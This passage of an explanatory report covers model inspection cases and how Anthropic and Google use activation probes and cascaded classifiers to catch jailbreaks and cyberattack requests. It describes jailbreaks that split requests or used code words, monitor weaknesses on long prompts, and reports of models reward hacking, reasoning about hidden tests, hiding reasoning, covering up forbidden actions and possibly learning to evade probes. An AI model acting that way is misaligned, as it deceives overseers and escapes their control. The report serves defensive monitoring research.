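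If engineers are the main users, many successes and failures of inspection probably never become public. An engineer who notices a strange curve can quietly fix the model before release. One who sees the same curve and approves the model, as many respondents did in Kaur and colleagues' survey, has nothing to report. Published cases are therefore a poor guide to how often inspection works. Caruana and Lapuschkin were also presenting methods they had helped develop, and a paper about heatmaps that revealed nothing would have been harder to publish. Journalists similarly have more reason to report on systems that discriminate than on systems that don't.

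None of these cases had a comparison group, such as a team that spent the same hours testing the model from outside. Inspection exposed faults only in models that nobody was using on patients or the public, while faults in systems already in use showed up in their results. This is partly because researchers could open the models they had trained themselves, but outsiders usually had only a system's scores and its effects on people.

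| System and model type | Fault | What exposed it | Repair and outcome | In use at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia risk: neural networks and readable models | Asthma lowered the predicted risk | Reading a rule-based model trained on similar data | Team kept the networks out of a trial; experts can edit readable versions | No, stopped beforehand |
| Horse pictures: Fisher vector classifier | Relied on a source tag | Heatmaps, then cutting and pasting the tag | Diagnosis only | No, research model |
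| COVID-19 X-rays: neural networks | Relied on markers and patient positioning | External images, then saliency maps and altered images | Researchers recommended better data | No, rebuilt research models |
| Extra health care: commercial risk score | Predicted cost instead of need | Comparing scores with medical records | Predicting health reduced the disparity | Yes |
| Epic sepsis model: logistic regression | Poor accuracy at many hospitals | Tests on local patients | New version did better; over 100 organisations kept the old one | Yes |
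| Rotterdam welfare: boosted decision trees | Discriminated by gender and ethnicity | Auditors' warnings, then journalists' tests on the model | City paused it in 2021 and later gave it up | Yes, until 2021 |
| Amsterdam Smart Check: explainable boosting machine | Uneven rates of wrong flags | Counting wrong flags by group | Reweighting worked in tests, but the pilot was inconclusive and the city stopped | Pilot only |

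## Deployed language models: monitoring internals to catch attacks

In most of the cases above, people found faults in live systems by checking results, because nobody was looking inside the systems. Anthropic and Google now monitor the internals of their language models while the models answer the public, to detect conversations in which someone is trying to get dangerous help. Their main tool is a form of probe that is simpler and needs less computation than most of the methods auditors tried on models with planted flaws.

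### From activations to a risk score

A language model computes thousands of activations for every token, at each of its layers. Like the digit classifier that small changes could fool, a linear probe turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. If $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, $w$ the weights and $b$ the constant, then

$$z_t = w^\top\psi_t + b, \qquad p_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}.$$

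Developers find the weights by training on conversations labelled harmful or harmless.

Suppose a model had only three activations per token, and the probe's weights were 0.8, 0.3 and −0.6, with a constant of −0.5. A token with activations 3, 1 and 0 would score $2.4 + 0.3 - 0 - 0.5 = 2.2$, a 90% risk. A token with activations 1, −1 and 2 would score −1.2, a 23% risk.

Probing a model's activations takes little extra computation because the model computes them anyway. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A probe that reads all of them needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

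The probe can score an answer as the model writes it, so a developer can stop the answer partway through. A single high-scoring token could then stop a harmless answer, so Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens during training. If one token scores 10 and the other fifteen score −2, the average is −1.25 and the probe doesn't flag the answer.

The labels cause another problem, because each one covers a whole conversation. A harmful conversation may open with the same innocent chemistry question as a harmless one, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% risk for that opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the penalty for a wrong score at token $t$ by

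$$c_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score. A token with an average of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with an average of −3. The probe can therefore give the innocent opening a low score at almost no cost, while a confident alarm in a harmless conversation costs it a great deal. Averaging and weighting each reduced the share of attacks that got through, and using both worked best.

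### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are named after a "constitution", a set of written rules from which the company generates training examples. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the original version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but increased the computation required by 23.7%.

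That version judged requests and answers separately. Attackers got past it by splitting a request into pieces scattered through a long document, or by having the model answer in code words that looked harmless when read without the request. These attacks also made the model less capable. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another.

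Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, a language model that reads the answer together with the request. It cost 50% more to run. They then built a cascade, in which a smaller model screened everything and passed about 10% of it to a larger one. Finally, they replaced the smaller model with a linear probe that reads every layer. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system bases its decision on both scores:

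$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

A cascade suits this task because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 of every million conversations are harmful, and a monitor catches 90 of them but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. That would be about 1,000 false flags, so more than nine in ten flags would be wrong. If a flag only leads to a closer check, users never notice most of these mistakes.

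The table compares the four systems, with the cost of the previous generation set at 100. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that worked on at least six of eight test questions.

| System | Cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade without probe | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
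| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, in which the system scored real traffic without acting on its decisions. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. However, when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the previous generation, it refused only 0.073% of queries, and the drop from that rate is about a third.

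### What the probe contributed

The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier, but the probe accounts for only part of the saving. The cascade without a probe had already cut compute by a factor of 5.4. Some of that reduction came from newer models and more efficient software, since the updated larger classifier by itself used a third as much compute as the old one.

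Adding the probe cut the cost by a further factor of eight. The probe replaced the small screening model, which had accounted for about 77% of the cascade's cost. Passing on 5.5% of traffic instead of 10% then nearly halved the remaining cost. Anthropic estimates that the whole system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

The attack tests don't show that the probe made the system harder to break. If the final system had been as vulnerable as the cascade without a probe, attackers would have found 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average in that many queries, and one or none about half the time. The tests also differed in other ways, such as which Claude model the system guarded, and the final system refused slightly more live traffic than the cascade without a probe.

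Better evidence comes from about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts by people whose attacks Cunningham and colleagues had not used in training. They set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chats. The probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks, fewer than the small screening model and almost as few as the Haiku classifier. Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's worked much better than using either alone, and better than combining the two text classifiers.

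The reason seems to be that the probe makes different mistakes. The two text classifiers ranked the attacks more similarly to each other than the probe and the Haiku classifier did. So besides saving money, using the internals apparently provided some information that reading the text did not. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weighting of scores on the same attacks they used for the comparison, which biases the results in favor of the combinations, but for the probe and the Haiku classifier, equal weights did nearly as well. Used alone, the probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions.

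### What "no universal jailbreak" meant

Outside testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system for rewards of up to $35,000. They had to find one strategy to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. For each question, language models wrote a list of key points based on the answers of a model without safeguards. An attack succeeded on a question if the answer covered at least half as many points as the unprotected model's answer.

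"No universal jailbreak" means that no single strategy succeeded on all eight questions by this standard. Testers could still get harmful answers, and one found a strategy, after 30 hours, that worked on at least six of the eight.

Whether the attack counts as universal depends on the definition. Cunningham and colleagues also quote an older one, under which a universal jailbreak is a strategy that consistently works on a majority of the target questions. The attack worked on six of eight, so it seems to meet that definition.

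The cascade without a probe gives another reason for caution. Testers in the reward programme also found no strategy that worked on all eight questions against it, but expert attackers outside the programme later found one, using considerable effort and automated tools. Human testers may no longer be the hardest test available. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company met its goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its reward-programme participants combined.

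### Probes for Gemini

A probe trained on one kind of conversation can fail badly on another. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, as described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. This is difficult because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers.

Most of the probes were trained only on short prompts, then tested on long ones, in which a harmful request might appear among several repositories of ordinary code. A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones.

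A probe that averages its scores over all tokens can miss a harmful request in a long prompt because the other tokens lower the average. Suppose a harmful request takes up 100 tokens, each scoring 4, and every other token scores −1. The average is 1.5 in a prompt of 200 tokens, which the probe flags, but −0.995 in a prompt of 100,000 tokens, which it misses.

An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, did little better on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues then used the highest token score instead of an average. This caught nearly all the long attacks but raised more false alarms, because a long prompt has many more chances for a harmless token to score highly.

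The design they selected is a compromise. It slides a window of ten tokens along the prompt, takes a weighted average within each window, and uses the highest result:

$$\max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j},$$

where $v_j$ is a token's score and $\alpha_j$ its learned weight. The probe adds up the results of ten such calculations, each with its own learned weights. Like Anthropic's averaging over 16 tokens, this prevents one odd token from raising an alarm, but a short harmful passage can still do so. The table shows error rates in per cent:

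| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 0.5 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 0.0 |
| Highest-score probe | 15.3 | 0.4 | 30.5 | 7.8 |
| Selected probe | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 1.2 |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 1.2 |
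| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 0.7 |

Training on long prompts also solved the problem but made training 22 times more expensive. None of the classifiers was best at everything. The selected probe missed about twice as many multi-turn attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was asked to judge the text, but it raised fewer false alarms on short, harmless security questions (6.7% compared with 14.1%).

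Kramár and colleagues also combined the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe decides the clear cases, whether positive or negative, and the language model reads only the uncertain ones. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower overall error than either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide. Attackers who adapt to a monitor can still evade it, and Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of these adaptive attacks.

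Google has put probes to detect cyberattack misuse into public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the work. The error rates in the table come from test sets, so they don't show how many attacks the deployed probes catch.

### How probe performance scales

Every new model needs its own probe, because a probe's weights fit only one model's activations. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) examined whether a developer can predict how well a probe will work before training it. The study tested two designs on 20 models from five families, with up to a million labelled examples for each of six tasks. One design reads only the last token at a single layer, and the other is the all-layer probe from Constitutional Classifiers++, which Wei also worked on.

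Wu and Wei built their own datasets because many public ones were too easy. The words alone often revealed the label, so a probe could score almost perfectly after only 32 examples. Such a probe may have learned a shortcut, like the vocabulary of dangerous requests. So they wrote pairs of examples that differ only in the part that decides the label. In one pair, a person asks which printer makes passable twenty-pound notes in the first example and passable stage money in the second.

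They measured error as 1 minus the AUC, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 is perfect. With plenty of labels, the error for a model with $N$ billion parameters falls to a floor of about

$$E(N) = A\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

For the all-layer probe on the Qwen2.5 models, in a task that involves telling true statements from false ones, $A$ is 0.15 and $\alpha$ is 0.22. Each doubling of the model's size therefore cuts the lowest achievable error by about 14%. With $D$ labels, the error is roughly

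$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}},$$

with $B$ at 3,400. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the formula gives an error of 0.32 with 1,000 labels, 0.14 with 10,000 and 0.10 with a million. A 72-billion-parameter model would reach about 0.19 with only 1,000. So larger models are easier to probe, and their probes need fewer examples.

The constants differ between tasks, model families and probe designs, so a developer has to fit them on smaller models first. Wu and Wei did this and predicted the next larger model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases, compared with 54% using a straight line through the two largest of the smaller models. The formulas also help developers choose a probe design. For a 32-billion-parameter model, Wu and Wei predicted that the all-layer probe would overtake the simpler one at 9,300 labels, and it did so at 9,100.

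This study used base models, which developers hadn't yet trained to act as assistants. Its error measure also averages over every alarm threshold, while a company that can refuse only one query in 2,000 cares about performance at a single, very strict threshold. A probe could score better on Wu and Wei's measure without catching more attacks at that threshold.

### Understanding or another classifier

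Developers can use probes to look for misbehaviour by the model as well as by its users. In reward hacking, a model exploits flaws in the way its work is scored, for example by copying a remembered solution when told to solve a problem itself. This resembles overfitting, because the model gets better at earning the score without getting better at the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts by three leading open models on three common tests. Its examples include reasoning about hidden tests, so the rates may depend heavily on how reward hacking is defined. Goodfire compared average activations on simple coding examples to find a direction that accompanies the behaviour. It says its probes catch cases that a language model misses when reading the written reasoning. Independent tests of these claims would be valuable, because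 Goodfire sells interpretability tools and, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed it as one of four outside assessors in November 2026.

A probe is mostly another classifier. Developers train it on labelled examples and judge it by its errors, as they would a text classifier, and they don't need to know how the model works to do this. They don't necessarily understand the probe either. Even for a 7-billion-parameter model, the all-layer probe has 100,352 weights, and nobody inspects them individually. Kramár and colleagues also had an automated program write and test about 2,500 probe designs. The best designs from late in the search came with comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention", and the final design performed about as well as the one the researchers had selected.

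A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information about harm, but not that the model uses it. Researchers can test whether the model uses it by changing the activations, as Karvonen and Marks did in their hiring experiments.

Researchers can still learn something about what a probe detects. Goodfire looked for the internet texts that most strongly activated its probe's direction. One described computers built to run fast only during speed tests, and another described a program that hid information in images to cheat at its task. Neither resembles the coding examples Goodfire started from, so the direction seems to track something broader than a style of code. But this is far from explaining how the model decides to cheat.

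Many researchers hoped for much more; *The Story So Far* describes the aim of finding the circuits responsible for dishonesty or bias and redesigning them. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has since moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* says that the team now tries to solve practical safety problems directly and measures its progress on test tasks. By that standard, whether a probe beats the alternatives matters far more than whether it counts as understanding the model. Krishnan, who sees interpretability mainly as a means to other ends, could accept that standard.

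Probes support the claim that access to a model's internals lets people monitor it somewhat better and with less compute. They don't show the stronger claim, that understanding a model makes it easier to monitor, because they work on models that nobody understands.

### Why developers want such monitors now

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully by breaking them into parts that people could interpret. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that it too now concentrates more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. That includes monitoring for bad intentions that a model doesn't put into words, and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

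One reason to monitor internals is that developers may soon learn less from what models write. Many models reason in text before they answer, and a person or another model can read that text for signs of trouble. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Claude Opus 4.6 may already have left some of its thinking out of its text. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that natural-language autoencoders often found signs that the model recognised a test when it hadn't said so.

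Lindsey's other main reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators then want to know why the model did so, which its written reasoning may not reveal.

The possibility of unwritten plans is a stronger reason to look inside a model than the saving in cost. Another model can always screen requests for dangerous help by reading the text, and the probe mainly makes that screening cheaper. But if a model plans something without writing it down, the plan isn't in any text that another model could read.

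But it is also harder for probes, because they need labelled examples. Cunningham and colleagues trained theirs on labels from a classifier that read the conversations. A classifier like that can't label an intention that never appears in the text, so developers have to create examples artificially, as Goodfire did, and hope that the probe also works on natural cases. They also have to keep the probe's score out of the model's training or update the probe as the model changes. Otherwise, the model can learn to evade the probe while remaining harmful.
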